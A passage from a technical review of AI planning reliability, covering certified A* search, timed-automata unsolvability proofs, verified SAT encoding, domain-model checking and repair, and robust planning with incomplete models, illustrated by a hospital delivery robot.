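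| {at-pharmacy, has-medicine, door-unlocked} | 6 | 3 | 9 | open |
| {at-ward} | 4 | infinite | infinite | open |

Expanding a state means generating all its successors. The open states are those that A* has found but not expanded.

The invariant joins two kinds of condition with "or". The first kind covers each state that A* has taken off the open list, at the recorded cost or more. The second kind covers the open states: for each one, the heuristic supplies a separate invariant and a proof that no continuation can reach the goal for less than $B$ in total. For {at-pharmacy, door-unlocked}, this separate invariant requires a cost of at least 3 in every state, 4 where has-medicine holds, 5 where at-ward holds and 6 where delivered holds. A* reached {at-pharmacy, door-unlocked} at a cost of 5, which satisfies the requirement, so the proof can stop there without considering what happens after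 the robot goes through the door.

The planner does not know $B$ until the search ends, so when A* expands the first state, it can't yet write "cost at least $B - 3$" as a number. It writes a placeholder instead, and defines all the placeholders once it has found the plan.

In the earlier example, a faulty heuristic led A* to report the service-door route, at a cost of 9, as optimal, and a validator found no error. A certificate for the bound of 9 would need a proof that no plan through {at-ward, has-medicine}, which is reached at a cost of 5, has a total cost below 9. No such proof exists, because unload completes the plan from there at a total cost of 6. The verifier would therefore reject any certificate for that bound, catching the error that validation missed. It relies only on the rules of the proof system, not on the correctness of A* or the heuristic.

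Dold and colleagues calculate that logging slows A* by a constant factor, provided that producing the heuristic's own proofs slows the heuristic by only a constant factor. They show that this condition holds for $h^{\max}$ and for pattern databases, which store exact costs for a simplified version of the task. The result comes from analysing the algorithm rather than timing it, and the constant could be 2 or 50. The certificate also grows with the search, so a planner that generates a hundred million states will produce a very long one.

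Generality is the least certain of the five properties, and Dold and colleagues call it a conjecture. The main test will be cost partitioning, which divides each action's cost among several heuristics so that a planner can safely add their estimates. Dold and colleagues describe cost partitioning as perhaps the most important technique in optimal planning. They expect their constraints to handle it but have not yet shown this.

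### Tasks with durations

Temporal planners, which handle actions that take time and can overlap, would need substantial changes to output short certificates. Wang and Abdulaziz instead translate the task into timed automata, for which certifying tools already exist. A timed automaton is a machine with a finite number of locations and some clocks. It moves between locations when conditions on the clocks and variables allow it.

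Each action becomes an automaton that is inactive, starting, running or ending. Another automaton sets up the initial state and moves to a special location once the goal is true and no action is running. Each fact has a counter for the number of running actions that need it as an invariant, and no action may delete the fact while its counter is above zero. For example, while load is running, the counter for at-pharmacy is 1, so go-corridor can't start, because it would drive the robot away from the pharmacist.

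The system then works in four steps:

1. A grounder replaces the action schemas with individual actions.
2. An encoder, which Wang and Abdulaziz proved correct in Isabelle/HOL, builds the automata.
3. TChecker, a fast but unverified model checker, explores the automata and outputs a certificate that they can never reach the goal location.
4. A verified checker confirms the certificate.

The central theorem is that if the task has a valid plan, the automata can reach the goal location, so if they can't, there is no plan. The converse doesn't have to hold, so the encoding can be simplified. It checks numeric conditions that must hold throughout an action only at the action's start and end. The automata may therefore reach the goal by a route that is not a valid plan. The system then fails to prove unsolvability, but the simplification can't lead it to make a false claim.

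A bug in TChecker can cause a crash or a rejected certificate, but not a false verdict. The grounder is more dangerous because nobody has verified it yet. If it dropped the actions go-corridor and open-door, the robot could never leave the pharmacy, and the rest of the system would correctly certify this smaller task as unsolvable. The theorem also assumes that numeric quantities are whole numbers and that no action overlaps with another copy of itself. A task that needs such an overlap could therefore be certified as unsolvable even though a plan exists.

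Wang and Abdulaziz tested their system on 397 unsolvable tasks from five domains, with limits of 30 minutes and 48 GiB of memory per task. They compared it with the planners OPTIC and TAMER and the model checkers nuXmv and UPPAAL. They ran TAMER with two algorithms. None of these four tools is formally verified.

| System | Tasks proved unsolvable |
|---|---|
| nuXmv | 146 |
| TAMER (CTP) | 112 |
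| OPTIC | 106 |
| Wang and Abdulaziz | 75 |
| UPPAAL | 66 |
| TAMER (FTP) | 2 |

The verified system proved about half as many tasks unsolvable as the best unverified one, and 68 of its 75 successes came from a single domain, in which battery-powered robots carry pallets. The tools also search in different ways, so the gap is not due to certification alone. The system's own timings better indicate how much time certification adds. On two of the harder tasks it solved, producing a certified answer took roughly three to five times as long as TChecker's search alone (427 seconds versus 140, and 34 versus 7.5). The verified encoder usually takes a negligible share of the total time.

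Some certificates are too large for anyone to learn from them why a task is impossible. In one task, someone has to mend three fuses in a dark cellar by the light of a single match. The match burns for 5 seconds, each fuse takes 2 seconds, and only one hand is free. A person sees immediately that 6 seconds of work don't fit into 5 seconds of light. The system certifies this in 0.29 seconds, but a task two steps further in the same series needs an 835-megabyte certificate. *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (2025) points out that certificates in general verify that a task is unsolvable without making the reason easier to understand.

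The proofs also took a lot of work, filling about 43,000 lines compared with about 6,500 for the verified temporal validator. Anthropic's Claude models wrote more than 99% of the nearly 16,000 lines that deal with numeric quantities. Isabelle's kernel checks these proofs as strictly as any others, so a mistake by the AI can't produce a false theorem. However, about 800 of those lines concern what a numeric task means, and a person still has to judge whether the definitions there are right.

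### Proving the planner correct instead

A planner that had been proved correct would not need a certificate for each answer. *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning* (Abdulaziz and Kurz, 2021) took a large step toward such a planner. A SAT-based planner turns the question "is there a plan with at most $h$ steps?" into a logical formula and passes it to a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make the formula true. The planner translates any values the solver finds into a plan.

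The formula has a variable for every fact and every action at each step. One clause requires door-unlocked to be true at step $t$ if the robot takes go-door at step $t$. Another requires the robot to have taken open-door if door-unlocked changes from false to true between two steps. Several actions may share a step if they do not interfere. For $h = 2$, the robot's formula has no solution, because the robot must take load and go-corridor before unload, and those two cannot share a step because go-corridor deletes a fact that load needs. For $h = 3$, the solver finds the plan load, go-corridor, unload.

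Abdulaziz and Kurz proved in Isabelle/HOL that the formula has a solution whenever a plan with at most $h$ actions exists, and that every solution they translate back is a valid plan. Proofs of unsolvability rely on the first theorem, which implies that if the formula for $h$ has no solution, no plan has $h$ actions or fewer. Ruling out longer plans also requires an upper limit on how many actions a plan might need. The robot's five facts allow 32 conceivable states, so if any plan exists, one exists with at most 31 actions. With 100 facts, the same argument gives a limit of about $10^{30}$, which is too large to be useful, so practical use depends on tighter limits. Such a proof also concerns the number of actions, not their cost, so it doesn't rule out a longer plan that is cheaper.

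Abdulaziz and Kurz proved the translation correct in both directions, but they did not verify a whole planner, and their experiments used Kissat, an unverified SAT solver. Other researchers had already built a verified SAT solver, and Abdulaziz and other colleagues had worked on verified limits on plan length. Abdulaziz and Kurz describe their encoder as the last missing component of a fully verified planner.

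The verified encoder's main drawback is speed. It was about ten times slower than the encoder in Madagascar, an established SAT-based planner, and it often ran out of memory because it builds the whole formula before writing any of it. In the Transport domain, the SAT solver Kissat found solutions to 78 of Madagascar's formulas but only 2 of the verified encoder's. When the verified encoder finished, Kissat solved its formulas considerably faster than Madagascar's, but the reason is unclear.

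With certificates, the search can use any optimisation, however intricate, but producing and checking a proof adds work to every answer. A verified planner's answers need no further checking, but someone has to prove every optimisation correct, so most of them are left out and every search is slower. Wang and Abdulaziz consider it most likely infeasible to verify a solver that matches the best unverified ones. In favour of full verification, Abdulaziz and Kurz point out that checking a certificate can take as long as finding the answer, and that a verified program is also guaranteed to produce an answer.

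A slow verified encoder is still useful for testing fast ones. When Abdulaziz and Kurz compared the two encoders' formulas, they found at least 24 instances in which Madagascar's formula had no solution although a plan of the required length existed. Madagascar had in effect reported that there was no such plan, and VAL could not have caught the error because Madagascar had produced no plan for it to check.

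## Finding and repairing errors in the domain model

Validators and certificates take the domain model as given, so they don't detect errors in it. Checking the model itself means asking whether it is well formed, whether it has the properties its author intended, and whether it matches the world.

A program can determine whether a model is well formed. If the author declares door-unlocked but types door-unlock in one action, a syntax checker finds the undeclared name. KAVI, a graphical modelling tool that Li and Zhuo (2018) describe in *An Integrated Development Environment for Planning Domain Modeling*, checks for missing arguments and similar mistakes. A program can also check whether the model has the properties its author intended, but only if the author writes them in a formal language. As Shrinah, Long and Eder (2021) note in *D-VAL*, checking a model against informal requirements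 remains an informal process. Someone has to observe the hospital to find out whether the model matches it, because no program can work out from a PDDL file that, for example, porters park beds in the corridor.

*A Survey on Model Repair in AI Planning* (Bercher, Sreedharan and Vallati, 2025) uses an older scale with four levels. An initial model still has syntax errors, a compilable one can be parsed, and a runnable one can be used to solve at least some of the intended tasks. A proven model meets the requirements of its application and is fit for production. "Proven" is a strong term, because no one can formally prove that a model meets requirements stated in ordinary language.

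### Searching for a plan that should not exist

Suppose the modeller forgets to state that unload removes the medicine from the robot. The model is still well formed, and the planner still returns load, go-corridor, unload at a cost of 6. That plan works in the hospital, so the error might go unnoticed until someone adds a second ward and the planner returns a plan that delivers the same medicine twice.

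The author can catch it earlier by stating a safety property, which describes something that must never happen. Here, the robot must never still hold the medicine after delivering it. In linear temporal logic, a language for describing sequences of states, this is

$$G\,\neg(\text{delivered} \land \text{has-medicine})$$

where $G$ means "in every state". A model checker such as Spin explores the states that a system can reach and returns a counterexample, which is a sequence of steps that breaks the property. To use one, the author first has to translate the PDDL model into the checker's own language.

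A planner can do the same job if its goal is the negation of the property, here {delivered, has-medicine}. In the faulty model, the plan (load, go-corridor, unload) reaches this goal. In the correct model, the task is unsolvable because only unload makes delivered true, unload also removes the medicine, and the robot can't return to the pharmacy for more. The planner has to exhaust its search to establish this. An unsolvability certificate would let another program check the result.

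A counterexample shows that the model violates the property, but not which of them is wrong. If the hospital adds an action for driving back to the pharmacy, the robot can deliver one bottle, return and load another. Delivered and has-medicine are then both true, which violates the property even though the model is correct. The author has to rewrite the property to distinguish between bottles.

### Counterexamples that no planner would return

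Suppose the author also wants the robot to be at the ward only if it is carrying the medicine or has already delivered it. A model checker returns go-corridor as a counterexample, because this action takes the empty robot to the ward. But a planner with the goal {delivered} would never return this sequence, because it leads to a dead end. Shrinah and Eder (2018) call such a sequence an invalid planning counterexample in *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties*.

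These false alarms can lead modellers to restrict the model unnecessarily. For example, the modeller might add has-medicine to the preconditions of go-corridor. If a nurse then needs the robot at the ward for some other reason, the robot has to load medicine first, and the trip costs 5 instead of 4.

Shrinah and Eder found a similar case in earlier work by Smith and colleagues, who used Spin to check that every plan for a science mission would schedule five data-producing activities. The mission's data buffer held four blocks, and two other activities could free space in it. In Spin's counterexample, those two activities came first, while the buffer was still empty, and then four blocks of data filled it, leaving no room for a fifth. Since the planner's goal was to schedule all five data-producing activities, a sound planner would have discarded this sequence.

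Shrinah and Eder therefore include the planning goal $g$ in the check of a property $p$. With a model checker, this takes two changes:

1. Every action gets the extra condition that $g$ is not yet true, so nothing can happen after the goal.
2. The model checker verifies $\neg(F\,\neg p \land F\,g)$, where $F$ means "at some point". The formula states that no sequence both breaks the property and reaches the goal.

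Any counterexample must then break the property on the way to the goal. If an exhaustive search finds none, every plan for that goal satisfies the property. A planner can run the same check with PDDL3, a version of PDDL that can constrain the states a plan passes through. The modeller asks for a plan that reaches the goal and breaks the property.

Shrinah and Eder tried this on a cave-diving competition domain, using both Spin and the planner MIPS-XXL. Each swim or photograph uses up one oxygen tank, and the diver must always have a full tank within reach while inside the cave.

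| What the check included | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| The property only | The diver takes one tank, swims in and has no air for the way back. |
| The property and the goal of taking a photograph | The diver takes two tanks, swims in, takes the photograph and can't return. |
| The property and the full goal (photograph taken, diver back at the surface), with actions still possible after the goal | The diver completes the dive, then swims in again on the last tank. |
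| The property and the full goal, with no actions after the goal | None |

Shrinah and Eder dismiss the two-tank dive as a false alarm because a proper goal would require the diver to return to the surface. That is generous, because the diver's survival then depends on whoever writes the goal remembering to include that requirement, and a cautious modeller would treat the counterexample as a warning.

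Their definition of a valid counterexample also rules out detours, meaning plans that would still reach the goal with some actions removed. Stopping at the goal does not enforce this. Suppose the robot has a lamp it can switch on at any time, and the property requires the lamp to stay off. The model checker would return a plan that loads the medicine, switches on the lamp, takes the corridor and unloads. This plan reaches the goal only at its last action, but switching on the lamp serves no purpose. Whether it is a false alarm depends on the planner, because one that doesn't look for an optimal plan might return it.

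Including the goal also narrows the result to one initial state and one goal, so the model's author has to repeat the check for every goal users might set. Shrinah and Eder consider this acceptable because a planner also works towards one goal at a time. They add that goals usually involve only a few kinds of fact, so checking every possible goal may be feasible in some applications. The effect on running time varies. In their tests on an artificial model without errors, Spin visited fewer states than in an ordinary check because it could stop at the goal. When the model contained an error before the goal, Spin visited more states because it still had to find a way from the error to the goal.

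### Comparing two versions of a model

An author who trusts one version of a model may later rewrite it to make planning faster, or have a program learn a new version from example plans. Shrinah and colleagues built D-VAL to check whether two models are functionally equivalent, meaning that they can solve the same planning tasks, whatever objects the tasks contain, even if the plans differ.

D-VAL first uses a planner to find and remove redundant actions. For example, if the new version has an action that loads the medicine and takes the corridor in one step, the planner can get the same effects with load and go-corridor, so the combined action is redundant. A solver then looks for a one-to-one match between the facts of the two models under which the models work the same way. Matched facts can have different names, such as at-ward in one model and arrived in the other.

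Shrinah and colleagues prove that the method is sound and complete for simple models, in which no two actions have the same effects. Even the hospital robot's model is not simple, because go-corridor and go-door have the same effects. For models that aren't simple, D-VAL can confirm equivalence but can't rule it out. In experiments with 75 comparison tasks built from 13 competition domains, it confirmed equivalence in less than 43 seconds for every domain.

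Functional equivalence also does not guarantee that a model's plans will work. Suppose the author forgets that go-door requires door-unlocked. Go-door is applicable in the same states as go-corridor and has the same effects, so the faulty model can solve the same tasks as the correct one and the two are functionally equivalent. But the planner returns load, go-door, unload at an apparent cost of 4, and the robot stops at a locked door.

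### Repairing a model from example plans

When a plan conflicts with a model, the error may be in either one. VAL's advice for the nurse's plan was to make door-unlocked true, and a user who trusts the model would change the plan to do this. KAVI instead shows VAL's advice to the modeller, who uses it to correct the model by hand.

A program can work out corrections to a domain model automatically. *Towards Automated Modeling Assistance* (Lin, Grastien and Bercher, 2023) starts from a positive plan, which the modeller knows to work although the model rejects it, and compares it to the test cases that programmers use for debugging. *Told You That Will Not Work* (Lin, Grastien and colleagues, 2025) adds negative plans, which the model accepts but which fail in reality, and records which action fails. A single repair adds a fact to an action's preconditions or effects, or removes one. The program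 looks for the smallest set of repairs that makes every positive plan valid and every negative plan fail at the recorded action. If the set did not have to be small, the program could make any positive plan valid by deleting all preconditions and adding the goal to the effects of the last action.

In the model with the faulty go-door, load, go-door, unload is a negative plan that fails at its second action. A positive plan is load, open-door, go-door, unload. If preconditions can only require facts to be true, four single repairs make the negative plan fail at the right place:

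| Repair | What happens to the positive plan |
|---|---|
| go-door also requires door-unlocked | It remains valid. |
| go-door also requires at-ward | It fails at go-door, because the robot is still at the pharmacy. |
| go-door also requires delivered | It fails at go-door, because nothing has arrived yet. |
| load also deletes at-pharmacy | It fails at open-door, because the robot is no longer at the pharmacy. |

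Together, the two example plans leave only the correct repair.

Trying every combination of repairs would take too long in a larger model. Lin and his colleagues instead collect conflicts, which are sets of repairs from which any solution must include at least one. The four repairs in the table all belong to the first conflict. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. It chooses the smallest set of repairs that includes at least one from every known conflict.
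2. It applies these repairs and replays all the example plans.
3. If every plan behaves as it should, it returns the repairs. Otherwise, it derives new conflicts and starts again.

Some conflicts are conditional. If the algorithm tries making at-ward a precondition of go-door, the positive plan fails. The new conflict records that this repair works only if load or open-door also adds at-ward. That would take two repairs, so the algorithm tries another single repair first.

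### How hard repair is, and how fast

Deciding whether a given number of repairs is enough is NP-complete for models without action schemas. A program can check a proposed set of repairs quickly, but no known method finds a smallest set quickly in every case. Lin and colleagues proved in 2025 that the problem is NP-complete even when all the example plans are negative, meaning that they should fail. Their proof uses the hitting set problem, which is known to be hard. An example of that problem is finding the smallest hospital team that includes at least one nurse from each of several groups. The proof represents each nurse as a fact and each group as a task whose initial state contains the facts for all nurses outside that group. The model has a single action, which starts with no preconditions and must be repaired so that it fails in every task. The action therefore needs at least one precondition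 from each group, and the smallest repair gives the smallest team.

Example plans nevertheless make the problem easier. According to Bercher and colleagues, repairing an unsolvable task without an example plan is PSPACE-complete, as hard as planning itself.

Lin and colleagues found in 2023 that repair is fast in practice. They planted errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of the action schemas of 38 competition domains, which gave them 5,460 pairs of a faulty model and a positive plan. Their program repaired the model in all but one of these pairs within half a second.

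*A Constraint Formulation for Domain Repair with Ground or Lifted Test Plans* (Beriachvili and Bit-Monnot, 2026) expresses repair as a constraint problem. Each possible repair is a yes-or-no variable, and the solver looks for a solution that uses no repairs, then one, then two, and so on. On 4,655 cases of the same kind, this method found a smallest repair within a minute in 4,648, compared with 4,623 for the 2023 program, though it was usually slower.

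The constraint solver does much better than the older method on plans with gaps. A modeller may want the robot to drive to some room and unload there, without specifying which room. When the plans left all such details open, the solver repaired 437 of 440 models within 15 minutes, while the older method repaired 102 with an exhaustive search and 202 with a faster, incomplete one. The constraint approach so far handles only one positive plan at a time and no negative plans. Beriachvili and Bit-Monnot expect it would also work for models with durations but have not tested this.

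### Choosing among the smallest repairs

A repaired model can fit every example and still be wrong. In the 2023 experiments, about three quarters of the repairs corrected a planted error, and the rest made the example plans work in some other way. The 2025 experiments also measured recall, the share of planted errors that the program corrected. Averaged over 15 domains, recall was 26% with positive plans only and 44% with both positive and negative plans, so more than half of the errors remained in models that fit all their examples. The share of repairs that corrected a planted error was similar, at 70% with positive plans only and 67% with both.

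Negative plans are essential when errors make a model too permissive, as with the faulty go-door, because every plan that works in the hospital is still valid in such a model. Lin and colleagues built three small models of this general kind, based on typical problems in robotics. Their program found exactly the planted errors in all three when given both positive and negative plans, but it found no repairs in two of them when given only positive plans.

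Even good examples may leave several smallest repairs. Take the model in which unload fails to remove the medicine. The plan load, go-corridor, unload, unload should fail at its fourth action, because the robot has nothing left to unload. Three single repairs achieve this while keeping the ordinary delivery plan valid:

- unload deletes has-medicine
- unload deletes at-ward
- unload requires delivered to be false

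Deleting at-ward would make the robot vanish from the ward as it hands over the medicine, but the algorithm does not rank the correct repair above the others and may return any of the three. The modeller can rule out that deletion with another positive plan whose goal includes at-ward, but only if she notices the problem. Lin, Grastien and Bercher therefore present their repairs as suggestions for a modeller to judge.

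### Repairs that make use of names

A person rejects the vanishing robot at once because she knows what "unload" and "at-ward" mean, but the repair algorithm treats these names as arbitrary labels. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026), in *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, therefore asked language models, most of which anyone can download, to propose the repairs. They tested each model on 12 of the faulty competition domains, with and without the example plans. Their main score, $F_1$, combines the share of proposed repairs that are correct with the share of planted errors that they fix, and its maximum is 1.

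| Method | $F_1$ | Example plans that behave correctly after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic algorithm | 0.49 | 100% |
| GLM 5.2, without example plans | 0.87 | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, with example plans | 0.82 | 92% |

GLM 5.2 had the best $F_1$ score, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's repairs satisfied the most example plans. The language models recovered far more of the intended domain model than the algorithm did, but they give no guarantee. In one card-game domain, only 6% of the example plans behaved correctly after GLM 5.2's repair. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher conclude that language models are not yet reliable enough to repair domain models on their own.

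The high $F_1$ scores may also overstate the language models' ability. The correct versions of these competition domains have been public for years, so a language model may recall the missing precondition instead of inferring it from the names. A private domain model, such as a hospital's, would be a harder test. Either way, the proposed repairs are easy to test, since a validator can replay the example plans and reject any repair that fails on them.

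None of this helps with the bed in the corridor. The plan load, go-corridor, unload works on Monday but fails at go-corridor on Tuesday, from the same initial state. These two examples contradict each other in any model built from the robot's five facts, so no set of repairs can satisfy both, and Lin and colleagues' algorithm would run forever. The modeller has to add a new fact, such as corridor-clear, which their repairs cannot do. Bercher and colleagues mention one method, from Chen and colleagues (2024), that uses a language model to work out why a plan failed and can add new kinds of fact. But a person or sensor would still have to tell the planner whether the corridor is clear before the robot sets off.

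## Planning when the domain model is incomplete or wrong

Repairing a model takes time and requires example plans, and the hospital may need its medicine before the repair is finished. If the modeller at least knows which parts of the model are doubtful, a planner can look for a plan that works in most of the models she considers possible.

### Models with marked gaps

Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do (2011), in *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models*, let the modeller mark what she is unsure of. Besides its ordinary preconditions and effects, an action can have possible preconditions, possible add effects and possible delete effects. The modeller can give each of these a weight between 0 and 1, her estimate of the probability that the action really has it. The default is 1/2.

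Deciding for each annotation whether it is real produces a completion, which is an ordinary domain model. With $K$ annotations there are $2^K$ completions, and exactly one of them is the true model. Nguyen and his colleagues assume that the annotations are independent, so the probability of a completion $D$ is a product, with a factor $w$ for each annotation that is real in $D$ and $1 - w$ for each one that isn't. The robustness of a plan $\pi$ is the total probability of the completions in which it works:

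$$R(\pi) = \sum_{D \,:\, \pi \text{ reaches the goal in } D} \Pr(D)$$

Suppose the modeller has heard that the robot may hand over medicine only when a nurse is present, but can't confirm it. She adds a fact, nurse-present, which is false at the start, and makes it a possible precondition of unload with weight 1/2. She also adds an action, call-nurse, which the robot can use at the ward at a cost of 1. It may make nurse-present true, again with weight 1/2, because she doesn't know whether the bell is connected. Two annotations give four completions, each with probability 1/4:

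| unload needs a nurse | call-nurse brings one | load, go-corridor, unload (cost 6) | load, go-corridor, call-nurse, unload (cost 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | works | works |
| no | yes | works | works |
| yes | no | fails | fails |
| yes | yes | fails | works |

The short plan has a robustness of 1/2 and the longer one 3/4. No plan can be more robust than the longer one, because every plan fails if the robot needs a nurse and can't bring one. If the modeller were 90% sure that unload needs a nurse, the short plan's robustness would fall to 0.1 and the longer plan's to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55.

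Ringing twice would not make the plan more robust, because a disconnected bell stays disconnected and the second attempt fails in the same completions as the first. A more robust plan needs a different action. If the bell worked at random half the time, two attempts would raise the probability of success to 7/8. Nguyen and his colleagues stress this difference between an action with uncertain outcomes and an action whose fixed outcome the modeller doesn't know.

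The assumption of independence can matter as much as the weights. If the hospital connected bells only in the wards where robots need a nurse, the two annotations are either both real or both false, and the longer plan always works. If it connected bells only where nobody needs them, the longer plan works half the time, no more often than the short one. Each annotation has a weight of 1/2 in all these cases. In the 2013 version of their paper, Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do accept that a modeller could in principle describe such dependencies, but they doubt that the extra work would be worthwhile in practice.

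### When an action fails

A plan made from an incomplete model may well include an action that turns out not to be applicable. The definition of robustness depends on how such an action is treated. Under the strict definition, the plan stops and counts as a failure, while under the generous one, the action has no effect and execution continues with the next action.

The plan (load, go-corridor, unload, call-nurse, unload) has a robustness of 3/4 under the generous reading. If no nurse is needed, the first unload delivers the medicine and the second does nothing. If a nurse is needed, the first unload does nothing and the second works if the bell works. Under the strict reading, the plan's robustness is 0. Either the first unload fails because there is no nurse, or it succeeds and the second fails because the tray is already empty. This last case counts as a failure even though the ward has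 its medicine.

Nguyen and his colleagues argued in 2013 that the generous reading is critical in applications, because a planner that expects some actions to fail should be able to add backup actions. But this reading optimistically assumes that a failed action changes nothing. That may be true of an unload action that times out waiting for a nurse, but it is false of a drive from the pharmacy that ends against a parked bed, because the robot is no longer at the pharmacy. Which reading suits the hospital better depends on how each of the robot's actions fails, and neither definition lets the modeller choose a reading for each action.

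### Counting completions

A program can calculate robustness by replaying the plan in every completion, but 30 annotations already give more than a billion of them. Nguyen (2014), in *Planning with Incomplete User Preferences and Domain Models*, describes the successful completions with logical constraints instead. Let $n$ mean that unload needs a nurse, and $c$ that call-nurse brings one. On the strict reading, the short plan works exactly when $\neg n$ holds, and the longer plan works when

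$$n \Rightarrow c$$

Two of the four combinations of values satisfy the first constraint and three satisfy the second. Adding up the probabilities of all combinations that satisfy a set of constraints is a standard problem called weighted model counting, and existing programs solve it without listing every combination.

Nguyen proves that calculating robustness is #P-complete on both readings, even if all weights are 1/2. Problems in #P involve counting solutions, which is at least as hard as the NP task of deciding whether one exists. To illustrate the proof, suppose a ward has 20 bells, each equally likely to work or be broken. Before each of its many deliveries, the robot rings two particular bells to call the nurse, who leaves again afterwards. The plan works if at least one bell in every pair works. Its robustness is therefore the number of combinations of working bells that meet this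 condition, divided by $2^{20}$, and counting such combinations is a known #P-complete problem.

### Searching for robust plans

Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do's first method translates the task into conformant probabilistic planning. In that kind of task the planner knows only the probability of each possible initial state, and has to find one fixed sequence of actions that reaches the goal with at least a given probability, without any observations on the way. The translation turns each annotation into a hidden fact that is true or false from the start and never changes. For unload, the hidden fact is needs-nurse, and the translated action looks like this:

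```
(:action unload
  :effect (and
    (when (and (at-ward) (has-medicine)
               (not (needs-nurse)))
          (and (delivered) (not (has-medicine))))
    (when (and (at-ward) (has-medicine)
               (needs-nurse) (nurse-present))
          (and (delivered) (not (has-medicine))))))
```

The translation moves all the preconditions into the "when" conditions, so the robot can always attempt the action, as the generous reading requires. The new task has four initial states, one for each completion, each with probability 1/4. A plan reaches the goal with probability at least $\rho$ in this task exactly when its robustness in the original task is at least $\rho$. The most robust plan can be found by raising $\rho$ step by step. The translation creates one "when" clause for every combination of an action's annotations, so an action with ten annotations gets 1,024 clauses.

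Nguyen and his colleagues tested the translation with the planner Probabilistic-FF and a 15-minute limit. In one domain, robots load heavy containers onto trucks, and each manufacturer's robots have a 0.7 probability of all being too weak. A plan that uses robots from $k$ manufacturers therefore has a robustness of $1 - 0.7^k$. With five manufacturers available, the planner took about four minutes to find a 48-action plan for a robustness threshold of 0.3, and about nine minutes to find a 66-action plan for 0.4. The longer plan used robots from all five manufacturers, although two would have been enough, since $1 - 0.7^2 = 0.51$. When the domain had only two manufacturers, the planner met the 0.4 threshold with 42 actions.

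In a second domain, where satellites take pictures with possibly faulty instruments, the method ran out of time after a small increase in problem size. With four kinds of instrument, the planner found a plan with a robustness of at least 0.7 in under eight minutes. With five, it found none within the time limit, although such a plan existed and five annotations allow only 32 completions of the domain model. *Robust planning with incomplete domain models* (Nguyen, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) therefore describes the translation as limited to small tasks.

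Two other planners work with the annotations directly, and both use the strict reading. *Planning and Acting in Incomplete Domains* (Weber and Bryce, 2011) presents DeFault, which records the ways a partial plan could fail. The robot's short plan fails if unload needs a nurse. The longer plan fails only if unload needs a nurse and call-nurse doesn't bring one. A failure that requires one condition occurs in half of all completions, and one that requires two occurs in a quarter. DeFault therefore prefers plans with few failures that require only a small number of conditions. Comparing plans this way takes much less computation than counting completions exactly.

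Weber and Bryce compared this with a version of the planner that ignored the annotations during its search. That version solved 1,751 tasks, while the version that counted one-part failures solved 1,075. But when their plans differed in quality, the plan from the version that counted failures worked in more completions 629 times, and the other version's plan did so 155 times. Users who choose the version that gives more robust plans will therefore get no plan for some tasks the other version can solve.

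The other planner is PISA, which Nguyen and Kambhampati (2014) describe in *A Heuristic Approach to Planning with Incomplete STRIPS Action Models*. It tries out actions partly at random and judges each unfinished plan by estimating how it might continue. The estimate adds an action only if a goal or precondition would otherwise lack support, or if the action raises a lower bound on robustness that is cheap to compute. PISA calculates the exact robustness of a finished plan only if an upper bound shows that the plan might beat the best one so far. Nguyen's thesis compares PISA's final plans with DeFault's after 15 minutes:

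| Domain | PISA's plan more robust | PISA's plan less robust |
|---|---|---|
| Freecell | 56% | 39% |
| Parcprinter | 61% | 35% |
| Rover | 46% | 47% |
| Satellite | 46% | 40% |
| Zenotravel | 56% | 22% |

The thesis also reports that PISA's plans in Freecell were on average about 8,000 times as robust as DeFault's. Robustness cannot exceed 1, so the average can be that high only if some of DeFault's plans had almost no chance of working, which makes it a poor guide to a typical task. The table gives a fairer comparison and shows a moderate advantage for PISA. PISA was also faster in most cases where the two planners' best plans were equally robust.

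Using the annotations does not always help the search. Nguyen compared PISA with a variant that ignored them when estimating how a plan might continue. PISA was clearly better in five domains, but in Freecell its plans were worse than the variant's in 53% of the tasks and better in 12%. The results for Parcprinter were similar.

### Gaps that nobody marked

A robustness of 3/4 means that the plan succeeds in three quarters of the models the modeller thought of. None of those models includes the bed in the corridor, because she never suspected it. In the experiments above, the researchers made the gaps themselves, so they knew where each one was. A modeller who leaves out a precondition probably didn't consider that it might exist, so robustness is least informative about the errors that are hardest to find.

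*Domain Concretization from Examples* (2020) addresses gaps that the designer doesn't know about. Its method takes an incomplete model and examples of how people carried out the task, and searches for the simplest additions that make sense of both. The resulting candidate models can contain facts missing from the original. The method then weights the candidates and looks for the plan with the highest probability of success across them, using a translation much like Nguyen's. In the hospital example, it could find the missing fact only if people's behaviour reflected it, for instance if they always looked down the corridor before sending the robot off.

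Nguyen, Sreedharan and Kambhampati also extended PISA to use records of past successful plans. These records make new plans more robust and reduce how much the modeller has to annotate.

### Learning a model whose plans cannot fail

Records of past executions can also replace the modeller's estimates altogether. Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, start without any description of what the actions require or do. They have only recordings of successful plans, which contain every state and every action. Their method keeps as a precondition everything that was true each time the action was used. If $S_a$ is the set of recorded states in which somebody used action $a$, the learned precondition is

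$$pre_L(a) = \bigcap_{s \in S_a} \{\, \ell \mid \ell \text{ holds in } s \,\}$$

where $\ell$ stands for any fact or its negation. The learned effects are the changes that the recordings show.

Suppose the hospital has two recordings of the original robot, which has no call-nurse action. In one the robot takes the corridor, and in the other it loads the medicine, unlocks the service door and drives through. The learned preconditions are then much stricter than the real ones:

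| Action | Really needs | Learned: must be true | Learned: must be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| load | at-pharmacy | at-pharmacy | at-ward, has-medicine, door-unlocked, delivered |
| go-corridor | at-pharmacy | at-pharmacy, has-medicine | at-ward, door-unlocked, delivered |
| open-door | at-pharmacy | at-pharmacy, has-medicine | at-ward, door-unlocked, delivered |
| go-door | at-pharmacy, door-unlocked | at-pharmacy, door-unlocked, has-medicine | at-ward, delivered |
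| unload | at-ward, has-medicine | at-ward, has-medicine | at-pharmacy, delivered |

An ordinary planner can use this model, and every plan that is valid in it also works in reality. The argument has three steps:

1. The real preconditions of an action held every time somebody used it, so the learned ones include all of them. An action that is applicable in the learned model is therefore applicable in reality.
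2. The learned model also predicts the next state correctly. If a fact had the same value every time the action was used, the learned precondition demands that value again, and the recordings show what became of it. If the fact was sometimes true and sometimes false, they show what the action does in both cases.
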